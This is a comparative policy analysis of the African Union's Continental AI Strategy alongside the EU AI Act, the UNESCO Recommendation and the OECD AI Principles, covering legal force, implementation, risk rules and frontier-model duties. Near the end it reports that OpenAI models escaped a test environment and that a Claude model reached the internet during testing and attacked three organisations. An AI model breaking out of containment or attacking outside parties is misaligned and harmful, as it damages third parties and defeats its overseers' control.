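# The African Union's Continental AI Strategy compared with the EU AI Act, the UNESCO Recommendation and the OECD AI Principles

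## The four documents and what each can compel

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (the Strategy) is a plan for how the Union's 55 member states should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI) between 2025 and 2030. Ministers adopted it in Accra, Ghana, in July 2024. Three other international texts address many of the same issues. The European Union's AI Act (the Act) is a law. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation) comes from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The AI Principles (the Principles) come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries.

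Only the Act directly imposes duties on companies and public bodies. The Strategy, the Recommendation and the Principles are soft law, which states commit to politically but no court or regulator can enforce.

### Origins and form

The Principles are the oldest of the four. The OECD's governing Council adopted them as an OECD Recommendation in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. They consist of five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. Countries outside the OECD may also adhere to them.

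UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation unanimously in November 2021. The African Union describes it as the first universal framework of norms for AI ethics. For Africa, "universal" largely holds, since every African Union member except the Sahrawi Republic also belongs to UNESCO, whereas no African state belongs to the OECD. To help put the text into practice, UNESCO has since added a method for assessing a country's readiness and an ethical impact assessment, which project teams use to examine their system's likely effects on people.

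The Act began as a strategy too. *Strategy as Governance*, by the legal scholars Yilma and Wodajo (2025), traces it to two European Commission papers from 2018, the second of which hinted at legislation to fill gaps in existing safety and liability rules. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, passed the law in June 2024. The Act is risk-based, meaning that its rules are stricter for systems or uses that could do more harm.

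Work on the Strategy started in 2019, when the African Union's committee of communications ministers met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and asked member states to form a working group on AI. The group was to study a common African stance, develop a capacity-building framework for the whole continent, and set up a think tank to assess joint projects. According to Yilma and Wodajo, the group first met in February 2021, chaired by Egypt, and little more came out until May 2022, when reports appeared that the African Union Development Agency (AUDA-NEPAD) and an expert panel were drafting a strategy. It was unclear even then whether this was the same process or a separate one.

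Work on the strategy sped up in November 2023, when the communications ministers approved a conceptual framework. The Executive Council, which is made up of member states' ministers, usually foreign ministers, endorsed the framework at its next session, and the African Union Commission, the Union's secretariat, was told to produce a full strategy quickly. The OECD hosted a dialogue with the drafters in March 2024, and the Commission held online consultations in April. UNESCO gave technical support. The Executive Council adopted the strategy at its session of 18–19 July 2024, a week after the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

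The Strategy sets out fifteen action areas. Several concern the adoption of AI in public services, in priority sectors such as agriculture, health and education, in private firms and in start-ups. Others cover the data, computing power, skills, research and investment that adoption requires. The rest cover governance and regulation, ethical principles, technical standards for safety and security, the integrity of information, cooperation within Africa, partnerships beyond it, and an African voice in global AI governance. The Strategy groups these areas inconsistently. Its foreword and executive summary list five focus areas: harnessing benefits, addressing risks, building capabilities, cooperation and investment. Section 2.4 lists six because it treats "an inclusive governance and regulatory framework" as a separate item, while the executive summary places governance under risk.

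### Who is bound, who checks, and what follows a breach

The Act is a regulation, the form of EU law that takes effect without national legislation. Its final article, reproduced as amended in Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, states that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". Its duties fall on the companies and public bodies that make, sell or use AI systems. National authorities supervise most of the market, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them.

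Fines for breaching the EU AI Act have three ceilings, according to Holistic AI, a company that sells compliance software. They are €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect information. The limit is the higher figure in each pair, or the lower one for small firms. In 2026 the EU extended the lower limit to somewhat larger companies, though not for prohibited practices.

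That extension came with a wider set of amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which companies may sell or use only if the systems meet set requirements, because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. They also gave the AI Office a new power to penalise the firms it supervises for each day of non-compliance, by up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase these penalties. With the amendments included, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs as follows.

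| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; duties on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; states must name authorities and set penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
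| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

In December 2026, the bans and transparency rules are enforceable, but the largest body of duties, those for high-risk systems, is still a year or more away. The delay also allows more systems to avoid these duties, because a high-risk system already on the market when they take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

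UNESCO's constitution places two obligations on member states for every recommendation that its General Conference adopts. Each state must submit the text to its competent authorities, usually the parliament or the responsible ministries, within a year of the end of the session. It must then report to UNESCO on what it has done, normally every four years. Both obligations are legally binding because the constitution is a treaty, but they are only procedural. A government can meet them by submitting the Recommendation to parliament, doing nothing more and truthfully reporting that it did nothing more. UNESCO cannot fine anyone, and the pressure on such a government comes from having to report its inaction in front of other states.

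The OECD AI Principles bind governments even more loosely. An OECD recommendation creates no legal duty, but adherents make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. An OECD committee monitors their progress by comparing them with their peers and reports to the OECD Council, but there is no penalty. The core adherents are OECD members. Among African states, Egypt adhered in 2021. A government that has not adhered has made no commitment under the Principles, even if its officials borrow from them.

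The Strategy's legal force depends on what the Executive Council decided. Under its rules of procedure, the Council can bind member states through regulations, which apply in all of them, and directives, which set an objective but let states choose the means. It can also issue recommendations, declarations and resolutions, which guide states without binding them. Paragraph 29 of its Accra decision, as Yilma and Wodajo summarise it, only "requested" member states to support the Strategy's implementation and promote it abroad. The African Union's founding treaty allows the heads of state to sanction a member that fails to comply with the Union's decisions, but a request contains very little that a member could breach.

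The Strategy also has no mechanism of its own for holding states to account. Member states are to evaluate their own progress, including budgets and targets, and the African Union plans to track them through a readiness index, an online dashboard and a review in 2027. On paper, this monitoring scheme is fuller than the one for the OECD Principles, but unlike UNESCO's, it does not rest on a treaty duty for each government to report.

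The African Union also makes binding digital law, by treaty. Its Convention on Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection, adopted in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in 2014, covers electronic transactions, personal data and cybercrime. A state that ratifies it takes on duties in international law, including a duty to create an authority that protects personal data. The Malabo Convention needed fifteen ratifications, which took nearly nine years. It entered into force on 8 June 2023 and binds only the states that ratified it. In the meantime, Yilma and Wodajo note, many African governments passed domestic laws modelled directly on European instruments. This history makes the Union's choice of a strategy in 2024 easier to understand, since an AI treaty begun then might well not have entered into force until the 2030s. The strategy covered all 55 members from its first day, but the Union has no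 means of holding them to it.

### A negotiating text or a plan for Africa

Yilma and Wodajo argue that the Strategy takes the form it does because it was meant mainly to state Africa's position in talks at the United Nations, rather than to govern AI in Africa. Those talks were over the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted in September 2024.

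Their best evidence is a speech by Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the African Union Commission, presenting the Strategy and a companion text, the African Digital Compact, to the Executive Council. He told the ministers that, once adopted, the two would serve as "advocacy instruments in favour of the African Common Position" in the UN negotiations. The timing also supports their reading. A first draft of the Global Digital Compact came out in April 2024, the month of the African Union's consultations, and the finished Strategy was ready in July. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the text was largely produced in a few hurried months and that its drafters never intended it as a permanent continental policy.

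Paragraph 29 only partly supports this reading. It contains three requests to member states. The first is to support the implementation of both the African Digital Compact and the Strategy. The second is to have their diplomats in New York argue for the African Digital Compact's recommendations in the UN negotiations. The third is to promote the Strategy in global discussions of AI governance generally. If the ministers had seen the Strategy mainly as a brief for the Global Digital Compact, they would probably have named it in the second request.

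The remaining evidence on whether the strategy was written for diplomacy is also mixed. In 2019, before anyone had proposed a Global Digital Compact, the working group's tasks already included a common African stance, so the diplomatic purpose predates the UN talks. But those tasks also included capacity-building and joint projects. When the Executive Council ordered the full strategy in early 2024, its stated aim was to transform the African economy and society while managing risks. The strategy also includes two phases of work, a review in 2027 and objectives for 2030, which would have been unnecessary in a paper written only for a negotiation that would close in September 2024.

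The Strategy describes its purpose as domestication, the African Union's word for turning a continental text into national strategies, laws and institutions. The African Union says member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for this, but it is less clear what the work involves. In one passage, domestication means developing and implementing a national AI strategy. Elsewhere, the African Union wants governments to review their laws on data protection, intellectual property, consumer protection and other areas, find the gaps, and set up independent bodies that can enforce standards and offer redress. Yilma and Wodajo find this incoherent, and they are right that the text sets out no path from strategy to legislation. The most likely reading of the whole record is that the UN timetable determined when the Strategy appeared and how fast it was written, while the contents had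 a domestic purpose from the start. The haste may explain why the legal steps are so vague.

### Implementation up to December 2026

The African Union divided the work into two phases. The first, in 2025 and 2026, lays the groundwork through governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising, and training for officials at the Union, in the regional economic communities and in member states. After a review in 2027, the second phase starts the core projects in 2028. The Strategy gives no budget for either phase, but it proposes a regional fund for responsible AI, financed by development, private and philanthropic money, and two forums on financing by 2030.

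Phase one therefore ends in December 2026. During that phase, the African Union Commission was to write a five-year implementation plan that took account of the differences between member states. An advisory board on AI was also due by the end of the phase, as were centres of excellence to gather data and conduct research. The African Union also promised an independent AI ethics board, an expert group on peace and security, and an annual conference on AI safety and security, but set no date for them within the five years.

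The traceable output so far is mostly meetings and further non-binding texts. AUDA-NEPAD released a continental AI roadmap in February 2025, during the African Union's summit in Addis Ababa. It presented the roadmap as a complement to the Strategy, but Yilma and Wodajo found only high-level recommendations on governance in it, so it hardly serves as the implementation plan. In the same 2025 survey, they still treat the advisory board and the ethics board as proposals. Later that year, a policy dialogue in Ethiopia drew participants from more than 40 African countries, including heads of state, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration* from PIDA, the African Union's infrastructure programme. The dialogue is a sign of the political attention that phase one needed, but it falls far short of an institution.

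In April 2025, governments at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, Rwanda, adopted the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, the most prominent text of the period, though it was produced outside the Strategy's own processes. The African Union and almost all its members signed it. The signatories endorsed an African AI Scientific Panel of experts from the continent and the diaspora to give policymakers evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and economic effects. Yilma and Wodajo see little new in this, since UN members had agreed seven months earlier on an international panel with much the same role. Like the Strategy, the Declaration is soft law, so a state that has signed it and falls under the Strategy has commitments under both, but neither set is enforceable.

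The African Union stresses national strategies more than any other measure. In July 2024 it counted six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Yilma and Wodajo put the number at "close to a dozen" in 2025, though the documents they cite come from only eight countries, those six plus Ghana and Ethiopia. Zambia launched a strategy in November 2024 and Kenya in March 2025, which brings the total to at least ten of the 55 member states. The counts differ partly because of how they define a strategy. The African Union listed Ghana among the countries still working towards a policy, while Yilma and Wodajo count a Ghanaian strategy dated 2022.

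The number of national strategies is rising, but little of the increase is evidence that the Strategy works. Of the eight countries in Yilma and Wodajo's list, seven had a strategy before 2024. Their national policies came before the continental one, as in Europe, where several EU members had published AI strategies before the EU's coordinated plan of 2018. Legislation is rarer. Yilma and Wodajo found only two countries with publicly available AI bills, Morocco and Ethiopia, and neither had passed one. The Ethiopian draft would prohibit certain AI systems and impose criminal penalties for violations, which is more than the Strategy asks of any state.

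### The Act's reach over African firms

Some African companies have duties under the Act, though none have any under the Strategy. The Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) outside the EU when the system's output is used inside it. According to Recital 22 of the Act, the second rule prevents a European company from avoiding the law by sending its data abroad, having a contractor run a high-risk system there and bringing back only the results.

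*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines the Act's consequences for South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. Its main example is a credit score. If a firm in Lagos, Nairobi, Johannesburg or Cairo produces the score and a European lender relies on it, the Act may apply to the African firm even though its system never leaves the country. The same reasoning does not extend to a fraud-detection tool that an African bank uses only for its own business. The boundary between these cases is uncertain. The operative article refers to output that is "used" in the EU, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there, and Okoro and Radeljić list the meaning of "used" among the questions that still need interpretation. The difference in wording could matter to a Kenyan developer who does not know that a client passes results to a European partner.

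The 2026 postponement gives the credit scorer more time. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a listed high-risk use, so the heaviest duties start on 2 December 2027. By then the firm has to prepare documentation and testing. If it wants to sell the system in the EU, it also has to appoint an authorised representative there by that date, because the authorities can reach a representative in the EU more easily than an office in Lagos.

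Through contracts, the Act can affect companies outside its legal scope. A European bank that must document its own systems will ask its suppliers for evidence on data quality, testing, human oversight and security, and may write audit rights into the agreement. Okoro and Radeljić note that a contract clause does not make a supplier subject to the whole statute. But for a small fintech with one large European client, losing the contract could do as much harm as a fine.

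## How each document handles risk and development

A company's duties under the Act depend on how the Act classifies its AI system. The Strategy, the Recommendation and the Principles contain no comparable classification. They deal with risk through lists of harms, ethical limits and methods of assessment. The Strategy gives more space to promoting the use of AI than to restricting it.

### Sorting uses and sorting harms

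The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). EU legislators did most of this risk assessment in advance by sorting AI systems mainly according to what people use them for.

| Group | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring people's general social behaviour and penalising them in unrelated areas of life | Nobody may sell or use the system |
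| High-risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Provider and deployer must meet set duties |
| Transparency only | A customer-service chatbot | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine |
| Largely unregulated | A spam filter | No duties specific to the system |

The groups can overlap, so a chatbot that also decides who gets a loan has to meet both the transparency rules and the high-risk rules. One duty applies across all the groups. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Until the European Union softened this duty in July 2026, they had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough.

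A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight areas in that annex, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Some systems in these areas are not classed as high-risk because they do only minor preparatory work. That exception never covers a system that profiles individuals, according to *High risk AI systems* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

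The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. According to *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*, by AFME, a lobby group for Europe's financial markets, the provider must also run a quality management system. Before the sale, it must put the AI system through a conformity assessment, a formal check that the requirements are met. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out this check itself, so the Act relies heavily on companies' own paperwork, which the authorities may inspect later.

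Section 1.4.2 of the Strategy sorts AI risks into four groups by type of harm, rather than by how AI is used. Environmental risks are carbon emissions, the use of fresh water to cool data centres, and electronic waste. "System-level" risks are bias and breaches of privacy. Structural risks are wider gaps between women and men, job losses, unequal access to AI, and the unlicensed use of creative work. Risks to African values include disinformation, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, foreign influence on national sovereignty, and the misappropriation of indigenous knowledge. The Strategy attaches no duties to any of these groups. The section ends with a call for policymakers, technologists and civil society to address the risks together.

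A list of this kind can include harms that no single product causes. A company can test a hiring tool for bias, but no product test will show that automation is raising unemployment across a region. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) connects the environmental group of risks to Africa's experience of mining pollution in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria. The Act names environmental protection among its aims, yet heavy use of water or electricity does not make a system high-risk.

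The Strategy's list is a weak basis for legislation. Section 2.4.1 recommends "risk-based regulations", but the Strategy does not define the levels of risk on which such regulations would depend. In Nigeria, four AI bills, consolidated into one process, passed their second reading in the House of Representatives in December 2024 (Yilma and Wodajo's count of countries with AI bills leaves them out). One of the four has the same gap as the Strategy. Okolo and Raji found that it provides for risk assessment without dividing risks into levels, so companies cannot tell from it how much assessment their systems need.

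UNESCO's Recommendation has no risk levels either, but it sets a few firm limits. It says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, that a human should make the final decision where the effects would be hard to reverse or lives are at stake, and that governments should not give AI systems legal personality. The limit on mass surveillance is broader than anything in the Act, which bans specified practices, such as most live facial recognition by police in public places, and exempts systems used only for national security. The Strategy does not list uses that governments should ban. It warns of unlawful surveillance but also names policing and crime prevention among the public services that AI could improve.

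For uses of AI within these limits, UNESCO offers two methods of assessment. The readiness assessment covers a country's laws, social and cultural conditions, economy, research and education, and infrastructure, and shows what the government lacks. The ethical impact assessment covers a single project. The team describes the system and the people it will affect, asks whether AI is a proportionate way to reach the goal, and considers possible harms and measures against them. The team can do this before a public body buys a system, when a poor result can still stop the purchase. The African Union cites the ethical impact assessment as an example of best practice and recommends that states assess effects on women and minority groups before and after a system is introduced.

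The OECD Principles prohibit no uses of AI. Under their accountability provisions, everyone involved in an AI system should manage its risks throughout its life, according to their role, the context and their ability to act. The named risks include harmful bias and threats to privacy, safety, labour rights and intellectual property. Separate provisions call for ways to override, repair or switch off a system that behaves harmfully, and for enough information to let people challenge an AI system's output. Most of this resembles the Act's high-risk duties. The main difference in content is that the Principles leave developers to judge how much they need to do.

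### The weight given to development

Four of the Strategy's fifteen action areas concern rules or harms: governance, the integrity of information, ethics, and technical standards for safety. Eight concern adoption, capability or investment, and three concern cooperation. This count slightly overstates the share given to rules, because the section on the integrity of information is largely about teaching people to judge what they read, and the African Union places it under building capabilities.

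The reason for this emphasis is that Africa is short of internet access, computing capacity and reliable electricity. Internet use doubled between 2015 and 2023 but still reached only 40% of people. The continent had 1.8% of the world's 5,364 large data centres in 2023, and existing centres meet about a tenth of African demand. Power cuts are so common that many organisations run on generators. Most universities lack the processors needed to train AI models. Slow connections and rules on where data may be stored make it hard to use computers abroad instead.

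Data and skills are also scarce. Public and private bodies keep most of their data closed or lack the means to organise it, and a few companies hold most of the data on Africans. There is too little text and speech in African languages to build good language tools, and trained developers leave for better-paid work elsewhere. The African Union argues that building local capacity would reduce harm as well as bring economic benefits, because systems developed in other regions are likely to fit African conditions badly.

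The Continental AI Strategy supports its economic argument with inconsistent figures. In section 1.2, it says AI could contribute as much as $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy, which it equates to 6% of GDP. But section 1.3 gives the continent's GDP as about $3.4 trillion, which would make $1.5 trillion 44% of GDP. Six per cent would be about $200 billion.

The African Union attributes the estimate to *Sizing the Prize*, a 2017 study by the consultancy PwC. That study gave no separate figure for Africa, but grouped it with Oceania and the smaller Asian markets and estimated a gain of $1.2 trillion, or 5.6% of GDP, for the whole group. The 6% probably comes from that 5.6%. The $1.5 trillion may be a tenth of PwC's worldwide estimate of $15.7 trillion, since the Strategy elsewhere raises the possibility of Africa capturing 10% of the global AI market.

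A second estimate in the Strategy is at least consistent with the size of Africa's economy. It starts from McKinsey's forecast of what generative AI could add to the world economy each year. The African Union gives the range as $2.2–4.4 trillion, although McKinsey's lower figure was $2.6 trillion. If Africa captured 5% of the African Union's range, it would gain $110–220 billion a year, or 3–6% of its GDP. But the 5% is an assumption, and a generous one, since Africa produces about 3% of world output by the Strategy's own figures.

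Neither number shows that investment in AI has a high return, because a return depends on costs and the African Union gives none. It also concedes that evidence on AI's economic and social effects in Africa is lacking. The measured shortages support the case for development better than the figures in the trillions do.

### A credit score in Lagos

Suppose a lender in Lagos that lends only to people in Nigeria buys a tool that scores loan applicants from their mobile-money records and phone use. The tool gives low scores to market traders who deal mostly in cash, and the lender turns them down.

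The Act requires nothing here, since nobody in the EU buys the system or uses its output. If the developer also sold the tool to a bank in Lisbon, credit scoring would count as high-risk, and the developer would have all the provider's duties described above from 2 December 2027. It could not avoid them by marketing the tool as general business software that also scores borrowers. *High risk AI in financial services*, the Irish law firm William Fry's reading of draft European Commission guidelines, explains that a whole system is high-risk if its broad purpose includes a high-risk use.

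Under *Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Lisbon bank would also have to assess the tool's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, including who might be harmed and what the bank would do about it. A rejected applicant could ask the bank to explain the tool's part in the decision and complain to the authorities. *Democratic AI governance* (Unver, 2025) identifies these as the two individual rights in the Act. They belong to people in the EU, so the trader in Lagos would have neither, even though the same software had scored both applicants.

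Under the Recommendation, Nigeria has committed itself to promoting impact assessments, and one done well would probably reveal the problem with cash traders. It is less clear whether the Recommendation's ban on social scoring matters here, because it does not define the term. The Act is more precise and prohibits a score as social scoring if it leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the data, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A score based on repayment history would clearly be allowed under that test, but one based on someone's friends or late-night calls might be prohibited.

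A government that adhered to the OECD AI Principles would promise to encourage the lender and the developer to manage the risk of bias, each according to its role, and to give applicants enough information to challenge a refusal. The Principles do not specify how accurate the score must be or who checks it.

The African Union's Strategy welcomes the spread of financial services through technology and mentions tools that give farmers access to finance. But one of its guiding principles is that AI will not discriminate on the basis of "economic status". Read literally, this would rule out credit scoring, which separates people by their ability to repay. The principle is presumably meant to cover only unfair discrimination, but the Strategy gives regulators no test for telling a fair refusal from an unfair one. Its practical proposals would do more to help a Nigerian trader who is refused credit.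 They include independent bodies that can offer redress, and public registers that list AI systems, the groups affected and how to complain. Nigeria would have to set these up.

Any protection the trader has today comes from data protection law. Akana and King'ori point out in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* that some African data laws restrict fully automated decisions with serious effects. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 is one of them. A lender can rely on an exception for decisions needed to enter a contract, but the applicant can still ask for a human to review a refusal. The Act also requires an assessment before high-risk processing of personal data, but it sets no standard for the accuracy of credit scores.

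### Whether to build or regulate first

Okolo and Raji contrast the Strategy's focus on capacity and development with the EU's risk-based approach. The documents do differ in emphasis, but their contents overlap a good deal. The African Union recommends risk-based rules, registers, oversight bodies, standards for public procurement, rewards for people who find flaws in AI systems, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products for a limited time under close supervision. The Act also requires each EU member state to have a sandbox, although VdA, a Portuguese law firm, notes that legislators moved the deadline to August 2027. The Act's first article lists the uptake of AI and support for innovation among its purposes, and the first of the OECD Principles is inclusive growth.

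Comparing the Strategy with the Act alone also makes the EU look less interested in development than it is. The EU covers investment and skills in other documents, including its Coordinated Plan on AI, which resembles most of the Strategy more closely than the Act does. The African Union addresses risk and development in a single document, most of which is about development.

The remaining disagreement is over whether to build capacity or regulate first. The argument for building capacity first begins with the shortage of people to enforce rules. A ministry without staff who can examine an AI system will either ignore a detailed law or apply it only by checking forms. Critics cited by Okolo and Raji raise this concern about poorer countries that copy EU rules, and the EU's own delays with standards and supervisory bodies support it. Compliance also costs money, and start-ups make up about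 two-fifths of the more than 2,400 African organisations that the African Union counts as working on AI.

Companies have adopted AI without waiting for capacity to develop. Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026) report in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* that 87.5% of Nigerian fintech companies already use AI to detect fraud. In March 2026, Nigeria's central bank ordered banks and payment firms to install automated systems against money laundering. It requires yearly audits once a system is running but set no standard for testing one before purchase. Uduimoh and colleagues found no such standard in any other Nigerian or continental instrument.

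To see what a test might catch, one study had six commercial language models sort 150 messages written for the purpose. Of these, 66 imitated genuine alerts from Nigerian banks and payment apps, and the rest were scams or suspicious. Several models labelled most of the genuine alerts as suspicious or fraudulent, so a customer asking a chatbot about a real payment could get a false warning or a blocked account. The study used imitation messages and did not follow real customers, so it cannot establish how often this happens. It does show that a model can pass standard safety tests, which contain no Nigerian bank messages, and still fail at the task a Nigerian bank wants it for.

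Uduimoh and colleagues conclude that Nigeria lacks rules, not resources. That is persuasive for testing, because a set of 150 messages takes few resources to produce and the central bank, which already licenses the firms, could require them to use it. It is less persuasive for a whole AI law, which would need inspectors, courts and technical standards. Copying the EU AI Act would not solve this problem either, because the Act leaves fraud detection out of its high-risk uses for credit and finance.

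Narrow rules from existing regulators therefore look like the best answer to both sides. They need less capacity than a general law, and they can deal with the systems people already use. Akana and King'ori note that the data protection authorities of Senegal and Morocco have already acted against facial recognition under laws not written for AI. The African Union also calls the full enforcement of existing laws a crucial first step, and its timetable puts governance frameworks before the core projects. In Nigerian finance, by contrast, a legal duty to install AI came before any duty to test it.

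## What each document does about the most advanced AI systems

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, most in the United States and China and none in Africa. Only the Act places enforceable duties on these companies. The Strategy proposes African institutions to study and review large AI systems, while the Recommendation and the Principles contain general commitments to keep AI under human control.

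### Which models the Act covers

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for the products that companies build on them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The model behind a chatbot is an example. Because "a wide range" is hard to measure, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 start from the amount of computation used in training. A model normally qualifies if its training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, images or video. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that some models may meet these criteria without qualifying, and others may qualify without meeting them.

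Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that could come from the most capable models. The Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, it may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users.

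Computation is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do. A fixed threshold becomes less reliable as better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission called 10²⁵ floating-point operations an initial threshold and said the models in this class may change as the technology advances. The Commission can amend the threshold. If it does not, its power to designate models on other grounds will become more important.

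### Duties and enforcement

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the dangers that developers must address as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

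The Act limits these duties to systemic risks "at Union level". A developer that reduces the risk of cyberattacks for Europeans will probably reduce it for Africans too, because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. But the Act does not require them to look for dangers that would arise only in Africa.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting the duties. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show this another way. Under the chapter on safety and security, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and tests each new model against that limit. The tests cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.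 The developer sends the AI Office a report before release and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at that point (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will have to rely heavily on the tests that developers run themselves.

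In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports his criticism and describes the European Commission's new channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which might reveal such incidents sooner.

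In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

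The Commission may lack jurisdiction, because both incidents happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission can respond that the duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life, which under its 2025 guidelines begins with the main training run. This argument would be strongest for models that the companies were already selling or later sold. For a model that never left the laboratory, the exclusion probably still applies, even though the damage happened outside.

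### Safety in the Strategy

Section 2.4.4.2 of the Strategy, on safety and security, begins by defining a safe and secure system narrowly, as one that unauthorised people cannot access and that either suffers no data breaches or has operators who quickly find and contain them. A chatbot that met these conditions would count as safe even if it explained how to make a nerve agent.

The section then goes well beyond its definition, covering disinformation, gender-based violence, illegal surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also describes how an AI system that wrongly predicts a conflict could help to start one, as each side responds to the other's preparations. The African Union took its main list of threats from a British government paper on generative AI, which groups them into digital, political and physical risks. That paper forecast risks up to 2025, the year the Strategy's implementation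 began. It was an annex to a longer British discussion paper on frontier AI, which deals with loss of human control, a danger missing from the Strategy's list.

The Strategy proposes more ambitious institutions. A regional AI Ethics Board would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. A centre of excellence would analyse risks to political systems and critical infrastructure, and an annual conference on safety and security would bring together governments and companies. The African Union Commission would also lead Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI", meaning risks to human survival.

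The African Union does not appear to have set up the board, the centre or the conference by December 2026. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., August 2025) was still proposing an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, a year after the Strategy had promised one. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, July 2026) described a regional safety institute under the African Union as something Africa could build. The African Union could lead on existential risk without a new building or budget line, but there is little sign that it has. When the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, most governments from poorer countries spoke about power and capacity, according to Orembo. A South African delegate asked for frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries.

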